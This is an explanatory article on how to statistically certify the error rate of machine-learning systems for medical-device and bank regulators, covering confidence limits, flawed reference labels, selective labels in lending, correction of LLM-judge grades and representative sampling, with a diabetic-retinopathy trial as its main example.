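# Certifying the error rate of a machine-learning system for medical and financial regulators

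## What it means to certify an error rate

Certifying the error rate of a machine-learning system means testing the system on a sample of cases and then stating, with a known degree of confidence, an upper limit on how often it errs across the whole population it will serve. A machine-learning system is a program whose rule for turning inputs into answers is fitted to past examples rather than written by a programmer. The method of certification is ordinary statistics, similar to how a factory inspector tests some of the parts in a shipment before accepting it. Medical device regulators use such evidence to decide whether a diagnostic program may go on sale, and bank supervisors expect banks to gather similar evidence about the models they use to score borrowers.

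One such diagnostic program, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, and the program returns one of three outputs: disease beyond the mild stage, no such disease, or photographs too poor to use. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports its results at ten US primary care practices. Of the 819 people with a usable answer from both the program and the specialists, 198 had disease beyond the mild stage and 621 did not. The program correctly identified 173 of the 198 and 556 of the 621, so it was wrong about 90 people, or 11.0%.

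In a lending example with invented figures, a bank's program reads loan applications and flags the loans it predicts will default within two years. The bank tests it on 2,000 past loans, of which 100 defaulted. The program flags 60 of the loans that defaulted and 190 of the 1,900 that were repaid. It is therefore wrong on 230 loans (40 missed defaults and 190 false flags), an error rate of 11.5%.

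Both percentages come from counting past mistakes on particular people. A regulator needs to know how often the system will be wrong about patients and borrowers on whom it has not been tested, and a certificate is a way to estimate that from the count.

### The claim in words and symbols

The claim is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate of the system f on the population P is at most α. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives essentially this sentence as the typical statement of the field. An auditor of the eye program might write that, with 95% confidence, this version errs on at most 13% of the people it is meant for. The 13% comes from a standard calculation on 90 errors in 819 cases. It is two percentage points above the observed 11% because the 819 people may, by chance, be easier cases than the population they were drawn from.

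In symbols, let (X, Y) be one case drawn at random from P, where X is the input and Y the true answer. The error rate is

R(f) = Pr[f(X) ≠ Y].

Nobody can observe R(f) directly. The auditor draws a test sample S and computes from it a number U(S), the upper confidence limit, by a procedure that satisfies

Pr[R(f) ≤ U(S)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the sample. The auditor can then simply report U(S) as α. Or the regulator can fix α before the test, as a performance goal, and pass the system only if U(S) comes out at or below it. A system whose true error rate exceeds α then has a chance of at most δ of passing.

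### The parts of the claim

The letter f stands for everything that turns an input into an answer: the model, the cut-off above which its score counts as a "yes", the steps that prepare the photographs, and the software version. If any of these changes, f becomes a different function, whose error rate nobody has measured. IDx, the company behind the eye program, therefore had an outside firm lock the program before the trial and deny IDx access to it until the data were final. When developers later adapted an authorised eye-screening program to a cheaper handheld camera, they ran a new trial on 626 people, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation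 of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

P is a probability distribution that describes every kind of case the system might meet and how often each kind occurs. It can be pictured as an urn of tickets, each with an input on one side and the true answer on the other. For the eye trial, the tickets represent people aged 22 or over who have diabetes, no eye symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The same program can have different error rates at two clinics that see the same kinds of patient in different proportions. Some tickets may also have identical inputs but different answers. For example, two borrowers can submit the same file and only one of them lose a job, so on some populations even the best possible model makes errors.

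The auditor must draw the tickets at random and independently, so that every draw comes from the same urn and the result of one draw doesn't help predict the next. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the argument. Fifty loans to workers at one factory carry less information than fifty unrelated loans, because a single closure can make all the borrowers default, and an auditor who treats the loans as unrelated will usually compute a limit that is too low. The eye trial was not a plain random draw, because midway through, under a rule set in advance, recruiters began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough disease. They recruited 319 of the 819 patients this way. The raw 11% and the 13% limit above therefore apply to a mix of patients that an ordinary clinic would not see.

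The test sample consists of cases whose true answers the auditor has and the developers have never seen. Langford describes this as a game in which a "Learner" must commit to a classifier before a "Verifier" reveals the test examples. If the developers saw the examples first, they could tune the program to them, and the error count would no longer be good evidence of how the program performs on new cases. The true answers come from a reference standard, the best available method of establishing them. In the eye trial, three readers at a specialist centre voted on wider, stereoscopic photographs without knowing the program's answers.

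Confidence is a property of the audit procedure. Suppose 1,000 auditors each drew their own sample from the same population and tested the same system at 95% confidence. On average, no more than 50 of them would announce a limit below the true error rate, and they could not tell this from their own samples. The announced limit is α, and δ, here 5%, is the maximum probability that the procedure gives a limit below the true error rate. An auditor who wants a smaller δ, and so more confidence, from the same data has to accept a higher α.

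### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a case with the condition (such as disease or default) that the system clears. A false positive is a case without the condition that the system flags. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the system clears. Positive predictive value is instead the share of flagged cases that have the condition, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that do not.

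| | Eye trial | Invented lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 819 | 2,000 |
| Cases with the condition | 198 | 100 |
| False negatives | 25 | 40 |
| False positives | 65 | 190 |
| Error rate | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 72.7% | 24.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.7% | 97.7% |

The two error rates are nearly equal, but they don't show how many cases each model misses. The lending model misses four defaulters in ten. A bank that flagged nobody would be wrong only about the 100 defaulters, an error rate of 5%, which is less than half the model's. When a condition is rare, a model can have a low overall error rate without detecting any cases, so regulators usually want sensitivity and specificity reported separately.

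The share of diseased people whom the program misses is its error rate on the diseased population, so an auditor can certify it in the same way as an error rate on the whole population. Abràmoff and colleagues give one-sided 97.5% confidence limits of at least 81.1% for sensitivity and at least 86.5% for specificity. These limits certify a miss rate of at most 18.9% and a false-alarm rate of at most 13.5%. The limit on the miss rate is further from the observed figure largely because it is based on 198 people, compared with 621 for the false-alarm rate.

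A doctor with a test result wants to know its predictive value, but that depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. At a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease instead of 24%, the eye program's positive predictive value would drop from 72.7% to 30.5%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Most of the patients it flagged there would not have the disease.

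### Three claims that resemble it

A public benchmark score and a certified error rate both come from counting right and wrong answers on labelled cases, but the benchmark's cases are not a sample of the clinic's patients, and developers have often had years to tune their programs to them. An almost identical version of the eye program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, while the program's sensitivity in the trial's main analysis was 87.2%. Going by these point estimates, the miss rate rose from about 3% to about 13%, and the higher figure is the relevant one for the clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop and offer several reasons. In the laboratory study, the experts judged the same flat images as the program, whereas in the trial they had stereoscopic views of more than twice the area of retina, taken by experienced photographers. The program's images in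 the trial came from clinic staff with four hours of training. The trial also enrolled patients as they came forward, which left less room for a favourable selection of cases.

A certificate gives a population guarantee, which covers patients or borrowers as a group and doesn't promise the same error rate for each one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with a doctor who tells each patient a range within which their blood pressure should fall after treatment. The ranges may be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. A per-case guarantee would require a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given that patient's own age, history and symptoms.

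Collecting more data cannot provide the per-case guarantee unless one assumes something about the distribution, according to an earlier proof that Barber and colleagues recall. A method that meets the guarantee for every individual, whatever the population looks like, must give infinitely wide ranges for almost every patient whose exact combination of characteristics never recurs. No sample contains this exact patient, so the data cannot rule out that the system behaves unusually in this one case. When the system gives yes-or-no answers, the equivalent result is an equally useless limit on the error rate of "at most 100%".

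If the overall error rate is at most α, a group that makes up a share w of the population has an error rate of at most α/w. With α at 13%, the limit for half the population is 26%. For a tenth of the population the formula gives 130%, which is no limit. Barber and colleagues studied methods whose guarantee must hold for every group above a given size, with no assumptions about the distribution. They proved that, for prediction ranges, such methods can do essentially no better than relying on this formula. Anyone who wants a guarantee for people under 25 has to name that group beforehand and test enough of its members.

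Another difficulty is that "this borrower's risk" may not refer to a single number. A self-employed applicant of 30 with a mortgage belongs to the self-employed, to the thirty-year-olds and to the mortgage holders, and each group has its own default rate. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviewed the main interpretations of probability and concluded that there is no entirely satisfactory way to infer an individual's risk from group frequencies, though the concept of individual risk can still be useful to people who know its pitfalls. A certificate avoids the problem by giving an error rate only for a specified reference class, P.

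Certifying an error rate can also be confused with proving a property of a network. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a specified set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which a typical task consists of one image, a small distance ε and a time limit. The tool must prove that no change to the image within that distance alters the network's answer, or else find a change that does. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs and involves no probability, which is far more than sampling can deliver. But it establishes only that the answer is stable around one image. That answer may be wrong, and the proof does not show how often real patients' photographs fall inside the proven region. Ladner and colleagues write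 that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem", but even a complete solution would not give regulators the error rate on patients.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate that, like the one described here, rests on sampling and has a stated statistical error, but its samples come from a defined range of perturbations to the input. The certificate bounds how often the system fails under those perturbations. Applying that bound to patients or borrowers would require showing that the perturbations occur as often in practice as they do in the test.

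### Who asks for such claims

Device regulators ask for evidence of a system's error rate before it is sold. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that include AI, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and for many of them nobody can check the reasoning by reading the code. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), acknowledges that users may be unable to verify a complex network's recommendations. Counting mistakes on a suitable sample gives an estimate of the error rate without requiring anyone to follow the reasoning. The draft recommends test data that the developers cannot access and patients who represent the intended population. It adds that an estimate without its statistical uncertainty is generally not acceptable as the primary analysis. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026)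 reported that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that the agency aimed to finalise it within twelve months.

Bank supervisors take a looser approach. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, describes validation as generally happening before a model's first use. Banks then keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance creates no enforceable standards and leaves performance thresholds to each bank, so a certificate in the strict form above is one way to supply the evidence but is not required. Loan models are also easier to check against outcomes than most diagnostic programs, because the bank eventually learns whether borrowers repay or default.

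Buyers may turn to outside auditors when a vendor keeps a model's code and data secret. The Federal Reserve says that validating such a product remains important, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. Because an error rate is a statistical claim, an auditor can check it with a locked program, cases with known answers and a record of the outputs, without trusting the vendor's account of how the program works.

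### Four ways the claim can fail

The reference answers used to score a system may themselves be wrong. In the eye trial, specialist readers working from photographs identified only 6 of the 19 people whose retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Which of the system's results count as errors therefore depends on the reference standard.

The 11% may have been measured on the wrong population. It leaves out 33 people for whom the program returned no answer because of poor image quality, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic still has to deal with such patients.

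The inference from the sample to a limit on the error rate may be faulty, for instance if a developer tests twenty versions on the same sample and reports the best result as though only one version had been tested.

The system or the population may change after the test. A clinic may buy another camera, the vendor may update the software, or a recession may alter who applies for loans. A certificate that was correct when the auditor signed it may then no longer give a valid limit on the error rate.

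## What counts as an error, and who decides the right answer

An auditor counts an error whenever the system's answer, f(X), differs from the answer in the test record, Z. The recorded answer comes from a reference standard, which may be a vote among specialists, a biopsy or two years of repayments, and it can be wrong. The auditor wants to limit Pr[f(X) ≠ Y], where Y is the true answer, but can only count the cases where f(X) ≠ Z. The upper confidence limit therefore applies to the rate of disagreement with the reference. A larger test sample measures that rate more precisely, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the system's errors.

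### When the reference is wrong too

Suppose a yes/no system is wrong on 5% of cases and the reference is independently wrong on 5%. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases, so the system's measured error rate is almost twice its true rate. In another 0.25% of cases both are wrong, and the auditor counts these as successes because two wrong answers to a yes/no question agree.

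Often the mistakes are not independent. If R is the system's error rate, e the reference's, and b the share of cases on which both are wrong, then

Pr[f(X) ≠ Z] = R + e − 2b.

If the system and the expert are each wrong on 5% of cases, and they make the same mistake on 4%, they disagree on only 2%, so the system looks better than it is. If they make the same mistake on all 5%, the system gets a perfect score. Mistakes tend to overlap when developers train a system on labels from the same kind of expert who later scores it, or when the expert and the system look at the same limited image, as in the eye program's laboratory study.

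Since b cannot exceed e, the formula also gives a cautious upper limit on R, which is the disagreement rate plus e. An auditor who has an upper limit of 13% on the disagreement rate, and who knows that the reference is wrong on at most 5% of cases, can certify an error rate of at most 18%.

Finding e requires a better standard, at least for some of the cases. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, biased labels cannot be detected from ordinary records alone, because a difference between two groups of patients may reflect either the labelling or their health. The paper's suggestions include checking a subset of records more closely and, for some biases, running a dedicated experiment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, says dataset makers should document how they produced their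 labels and highlight those at high risk of bias. One of its examples of a derived label is the cost of a patient's care, used as a stand-in for need. A system could predict costs perfectly and still underrate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

### Panels, delays and treatment

Experts often disagree, and taking a majority vote reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. Three readers who each err independently on 10% of cases produce a majority verdict that is wrong on 2.8%. If all three miss the same faint lesions, the vote is hardly better than one reader.

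Dropping the cases on which a panel splits gives a misleading error rate. If the panel agrees on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the system is wrong on 36 of those and on 30 of the 100 disputed ones, its error rate is 4% without the disputed cases and 6.6% with them. The 4% applies only to patients about whom experts would agree, and a clinic can't tell in advance who they are. It is more honest to keep the disputed cases and report two error rates, one with those cases counted as correct and one with them counted as errors.

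In other cases, the right answer is known only later. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy studied personal loans at a large Australian bank and recorded whether each borrower defaulted within five months. A borrower who stops paying in the seventh month would not count as a defaulter by that measure but would over two years, so a certificate has to state the period. A longer period is usually closer to what the bank cares about, but the auditor must then test on older loans, made to people who may differ from today's applicants.

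Treatment can prevent the event that a system predicted. Suppose a hospital program flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment 40 of them would, but doctors prevent it in 30 of those. The record shows 10 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, although 40 of the warnings were correct. Hiding the program's output from staff removes its influence on the record, but doctors will still treat the patients they are worried about and prevent some of the predicted events. The definition of an error therefore has to specify a treatment decision, for example "would deteriorate without extra treatment", and nobody observes that outcome for patients who received the treatment.

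### Loans that nobody made

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a microlender. When loan officers had approved loans the model would have refused, repayment records showed which of them had been right, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

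The default rate among applicants a lender accepts can be much lower than the rate among all who apply. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a lender that approved 1,967 Spanish microloan applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way.

Without assumptions about whether applicants who got no loan would have repaid, the error rate on all applicants can lie anywhere in a range as wide as the share who got no loan. In an invented example, a bank funded 600 of its 1,000 past applicants and declined the other 400, and an auditor tests a new model on all 1,000.

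| Applicants | Number | Defaults | Model's errors, no assumption | Model's errors, with the assumption below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, model clears | 560 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Funded, model flags | 40 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Declined, model clears | 200 | unknown | 0 to 200 | 10 to 20 |
| Declined, model flags | 200 | unknown | 0 to 200 | 120 to 160 |
| All | 1,000 | unknown | 60 to 460 | 190 to 240 |

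The model is wrong on 10% of the funded applicants. Its error rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, and more applicants of the same kind would not narrow that range. The range in the last column is 19% to 24%, under the assumption that declined applicants would default at least as often as funded applicants whom the model does not distinguish from them, and at most twice as often. This narrower range excludes the 10% that the bank would have measured on its own borrowers. These ranges are calculated as if the counts were exact, so a certificate would also need an allowance for sampling error.

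Rambachan and colleagues develop a general form of this kind of assumption and apply it to 372,346 loan applications, about a third of which were funded. They measured a credit score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer (0.5 is no better than a coin toss). If unfunded applicants were as likely to default as similar funded ones, the AUC would be 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely, it would lie between 0.575 and 0.705. The choice of 1.5 is a judgement that the data cannot confirm, so Rambachan and colleagues also ask how much more likely to default unfunded applicants would have to be before a conclusion fails. On funded loans, the score's predictions were less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes. That gap could vanish only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded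 ones. A supervisor can argue about whether 1.69 is plausible more easily than about bias in general.

Comparing a model with the bank's loan officers requires less information than certifying the model. Where both would refuse an applicant, they are right or wrong together, so the missing outcome doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. The only missing outcomes that matter are those of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. In the table these are 200 of the 1,000, so the difference is known to within 20 percentage points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) prove sharp bounds of this kind in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. D'Amour points out that the bounds become tighter when a lender has randomly assigned applications to two approval policies, because the lender observes some outcomes under each policy that it would not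 observe under the other.

Lenders traditionally fill in the missing outcomes of declined applicants, a practice called reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, list its main forms: adding declined applicants with guessed outcomes, giving more weight to funded applicants who resemble them, and extrapolating from a model fitted to funded loans. All of these assume that the outcomes of funded applicants are informative about those of declined applicants. That assumption fails if loan officers turned people down for reasons missing from the file, and the data don't reveal the failure.

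Kozodoi and colleagues checked such methods against the randomly approved loans. The gains were modest when the aim was to train a better model. Their own method raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while labelling every declined applicant as bad cut it to 0.668. The gains were much larger when the aim was to evaluate a model. Their evaluation procedure takes each declined applicant's estimated risk from an earlier scoring model, draws an outcome at random with that probability, computes the performance measure, and averages over many draws. It reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC to 0.011, compared with 0.123 when they ignored declined applicants.

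That is a good result for a bank choosing between models, but it is weak support for a certificate. The procedure gives an estimate whose accuracy depends on the earlier model's scores, with no guaranteed upper limit. In a simulation by the same team, the default rate among the applicants a model would accept was about 21%. Evaluation on past borrowers put it at 1.4%, and the new procedure was still off by about nine percentage points on average. The cleanest remedy is to approve a small random share of applicants and test on them, which is also what made the study possible. Many of those loans will fail, which costs money, but the ordinary confidence limit then applies to all applicants.

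### Text with no single right answer

A program that drafts advice for a patient can give many correct answers, so graders need a rule, written before the test, for which answers fail. For example, an answer might fail if it omits an urgent referral or gives a dangerous dose. The certified error rate is then the probability that graders applying this rule would fail an answer, and it would measure something else under a different rule.

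The standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. The FDA raised both options in a 2026 discussion paper, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The two options lead to different claims. A system that gives unacceptable advice in 11% of cases would match a typical clinician who does so in 12%, but it would fail a fixed limit of 5%. The comparison also depends on whether the typical clinician is a specialist or a generalist.

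Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, grade the answers. Researchers commonly report the raw grades without correction, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes. Let θ be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the judge fails, and c the share of good answers that it passes. The judge then fails a share

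p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

If 5% of a system's answers are wrong (θ), a judge that fails 80% of the wrong answers (s) and passes 90% of the correct ones (c) will fail 13.5% of all answers. A lenient judge with s at 50% and c at 99% will fail only 3.5%, which makes the same system look better than it is.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a way to remove this bias. The judge grades a large set of n answers. Clinicians and the judge both grade a separate random set of m answers, which shows how far the judge's failure rate is from theirs. The auditor subtracts that gap:

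estimate = (judge's failure rate on the n answers) − (judge's failure rate on the m answers − clinicians' failure rate on the m answers).

Suppose the judge fails 13.5% of 10,000 answers. On another 500 answers, which clinicians also grade, the judge fails 68 (13.6%) and the clinicians fail 24 (4.8%). The judge's failure rate on those 500 is 8.8 points higher than the clinicians', so we subtract 8.8 points from 13.5% and estimate that clinicians would fail 4.7% of all the answers. On average, this method gives the clinicians' failure rate however poor the judge is, provided the 500 are chosen at random from the same pool of answers as the 10,000.

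A poor judge does make the estimate noisier, and when bad answers are rare this matters a great deal. By the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate above has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The 500 clinicians' grades alone would give about 1.0, so adding 10,000 machine grades has made things worse. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

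estimate = (clinicians' rate on m) + λ × (judge's rate on n − judge's rate on m).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.27, which lowers the standard error to 0.88 points, as if the clinicians had graded about 617 answers instead of 500. With a much better judge (s at 95%, c at 99%), the same 500 grades would give the precision of about 1,950. The reduction in human grading depends heavily on the judge's quality, which the auditor learns only from human grades.

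Tests on real data have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. Without correction, the nominal 90% intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six pairings of model and dataset. The PPI++ intervals, which used human labels for a tenth of the cases, contained it about 90% of the time. But they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, no narrower than the roughly 23 to 26 points that the standard formula gives for those 40 to 50 human labels alone. Preferences are harder to judge than factual mistakes, and both models were weak at the task.

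Very small samples of human-labelled items are also risky, because the usual confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-labelled items for its software. That is far too few to certify a low error rate, because if 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 15 will contain no bad answers almost half the time.

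Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for certification. It converts the permitted error rate into the rate at which the judge would report errors, so a 5% limit becomes 13.5% for the first judge above. It then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty in both samples, and the system passes only if the rate at which the judge reports errors is below the lowered threshold. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test is less likely to pass good systems than prediction-powered methods are, but it shows the auditor the judge's two error rates, so the auditor can reject a judge that is too inaccurate to use.

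A judge model's error rates on one system's answers may not carry over to another's. When Fiedler had one model judge biology answers, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge) was 0.38 for answers from one system and 0.09 for answers from another. Using one system's correction for both can reverse a comparison, so that the worse system appears better with high confidence. A vendor that updates its model therefore needs people to grade a new sample of its answers.

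None of these methods corrects the clinicians' errors, so if the graders and the judge share a blind spot, the corrected estimate contains it too. Independence from the developer matters for the same reason. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), under the FDA's paper a language model that grades answers would be expected to be independent of the developer, just as a human expert would.

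### The system alone and the person using it

Most diagnostic and lending programs advise a person who makes the final decision. The program's own error rate can differ from that of the person using it, and neither rate determines the other. Suppose a program misses 10% of tumours, a radiologist working alone misses 15%, and their misses are independent. If the radiologist follows up everything that either of them finds, the pair misses 1.5% but also follows up both sets of false alarms. If the radiologist acts only when both agree, the pair misses 23.5%. A radiologist who copies the program misses 10%.

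Reader studies directly measure the combined performance of clinicians and the program. Clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the program's output, usually some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The result depends on the sample of readers as well as the sample of cases. Ten radiologists who each read 500 scans provide 5,000 readings, but these are not independent, because each radiologist brings the same habits to all 500 scans. The readers also know that no patient's care depends on their answers, so they may follow or ignore the program more readily than they would at work.

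A randomised trial in real use avoids that artificial setting. The design of Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly assigns cases to reach the decision-maker with or without an AI recommendation, and a human makes every decision. This also gets round the selective labels problem when the aim is to compare decisions made with and without the system. Suppose loan officers handle 1,000 applicants without the system and approve 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. With the system, officers handle another 1,000 and approve 620, of whom 570 repay and 50 default. Nobody knows how many creditworthy applicants either group contained, but random assignment makes the expected number, G, the same. The officers' errors are the defaulters they approved plus the creditworthy people they refused. That gives 60 + (G − 540) errors without the system and 50 + (G − 570) with it. G cancels in the subtraction,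 leaving 40 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants with the system. The trial can therefore estimate how much the system helps, but the error rate itself, with or without the system, still depends on G.

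## The population the claim is about

The phrase "adults with diabetes in primary care" describes who may belong to a population, but an error rate also depends on how common each kind of patient is. If patients of kind k make up a share wₖ of the population, and the system is wrong about a fraction rₖ of them, then

R(f) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The phrase does not specify these shares. In the eye trial, the program raised fewer false alarms among people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because younger retinas often have a highly reflective membrane that the program can mistake for a sign of disease. A clinic with younger patients should therefore expect more false alarms from the same program.

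### From a phrase to a distribution

An auditor has to fix the inclusion rules, sites, equipment, time period and sampling frame to define the distribution. The sampling frame is the list or stream of people from which the test cases come. In the eye trial, it was people who attended one of ten primary care practices and agreed to take part. People with diabetes who rarely see a doctor were unlikely to be included, and their eyes may well be worse.

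The description of the population should include the equipment, because the same patient produces a different input on a different camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The developers ran a new trial with this camera at eight practices from March to November 2023, so its sample represents those months and practices.

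In its January 2025 draft, the FDA lists characteristics that a developer should describe when arguing that test data are representative. They include disease severity and subtype, other illnesses, age, sex, race, height, weight, the devices and settings used to collect the data, and, for some devices, whether the patient was walking or resting. If a characteristic is missing from the records, the developer should explain why the data are still usable. An auditor can compare the distribution of each listed characteristic in the sample and the population, but even if they all match, the two may differ in something nobody recorded.

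### Intended, sampled and encountered

The intended population is the one described in the certificate or on the product's label. The sampled population is the one the test cases came from, and the encountered population is the set of cases the system receives after release. The confidence limit applies to the sampled population. Extending it to the intended population requires an argument that the test cases were sampled fairly from that population, and extending it to the encountered population also requires that people use the system as the label describes.

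The FDA originally authorised the eye program for adults of 22 and over, but *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports using it on young people, without the drops that widen the pupil. The paper cites pilot studies that found the drops unnecessary at that age, whereas almost a quarter of the adults in the original trial had needed them. The adult trial provides no limit on the error rate for these younger patients. Given what that trial found about younger retinas, the false-alarm rate would be the first thing to check.

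Samples of patients can also differ even when their descriptions are similar. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival program, with more than 1,200 patients who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The patients in the first program's trial fit a close description. A buyer still can't rank the two programs by their published error rates, because one set of patients may have been easier to diagnose.

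### Severe cases, healthy controls and handy archives

A test made up of very ill patients and very healthy ones is easier than ordinary practice. Statisticians call this the spectrum effect, and the eye trial shows how large it can be. The program caught 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight (97.4%) and 136 of the other 160 who had disease beyond the mild stage (85.0%), for an overall sensitivity of 87.4%. If the researchers had recruited only people with sight-threatening disease, the program would have appeared to miss about 3% of patients instead of 13%.

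Using very healthy controls inflates specificity in the same way. The program flagged 13 of the 26 people who had drusen (yellow deposits under the retina) or wasting of the retina's pigment layer, compared with 29% of all patients. The sample is small, and some of the 13 may also have had retinopathy. But an archive of perfectly healthy eyes would contain no such patients, so it couldn't be used to test how the program handles them.

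Archives assembled for another purpose can contain accidental clues. One of the FDA's examples is a ruler in photographs of melanomas. Suppose 90% of the melanoma photographs in an archive include a ruler, but only 10% of the photographs of harmless moles do. A program that has learned only to detect rulers will have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on that archive. In a clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph, it will flag every patient. Drawing the test sample at random from the archive won't reveal the problem, because the test cases contain the same clue as the training cases.

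### Choosing the sites

A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner, and only data from elsewhere will reveal this, so the FDA says in the draft that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA considers a single test site generally inappropriate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites or health care systems may be enough. It recommends a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. It also says developers who use foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the US. These are draft recommendations, and the figure of three is an example, but the principle behind them is firmer. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that developers should validate all AI algorithms in the intended use population (MedTech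 Dive, 2026).

Testing at three sites is far better than testing at one, but three is still a small sample. If a program's error rate averages 10% across all clinics, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between clinics, a test on 10,000 patients at one clinic measures that clinic's rate almost exactly, but that rate is typically about 4 points from the average. The typical gap falls to 2.3 points with three clinics chosen at random and to 1.3 with ten, but testing more patients at the same clinics does not reduce it.

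Developers rarely choose clinics at random. They choose clinics with good records and staff who have time for research, and these clinics may also take better photographs. In the eye trial, a statistical check found no significant differences in accuracy between the ten practices. But each practice averaged only about 20 patients with the disease, so the check could have detected only large differences in sensitivity.

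### Enriching the sample and correcting for it

If 1% of patients have a disease, an auditor needs about 20,000 random patients to find 200 with it. The usual way round this is enrichment, which means deliberately recruiting more cases with the condition than chance would supply. The sample then has the wrong shares, and the auditor has to restore them with weights:

weight of a case = share of its kind in the population ÷ share of its kind in the sample.

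Suppose the auditor tests 200 patients with the disease and 800 without it. The system misses 20 of the 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800, so it is wrong on 60 of 1,000 cases, or 6.0%. To estimate the error rate in a population where 1% of patients have the disease, the auditor gives each diseased patient a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 and each healthy patient a weight of 0.99/0.80 = 1.2375. The weighted errors total 20 × 0.05 + 40 × 1.2375 = 50.5, which gives an error rate of 5.05%. The positive predictive value changes much more, from 82% in the sample (180 of the 220 flagged patients) to 15% in the population.

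Weighting by disease alone is enough only if the recruited patients resemble other patients with the same disease status, which may not have been true in the eye trial. Recruiters found the 319 higher-risk patients by looking for an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) above 9.0% or a raised fasting glucose, according to Veeva's *A Multi-Center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Of these, 101 had the disease and 218 did not. Those 218 made up 35% of the patients counted as disease-free, and because their blood sugar was poorly controlled, they may have had more borderline changes in their eyes. The researchers had planned for this and specified a corrected specificity in advance, which was 90.7%, compared with 89.5% in the raw counts.

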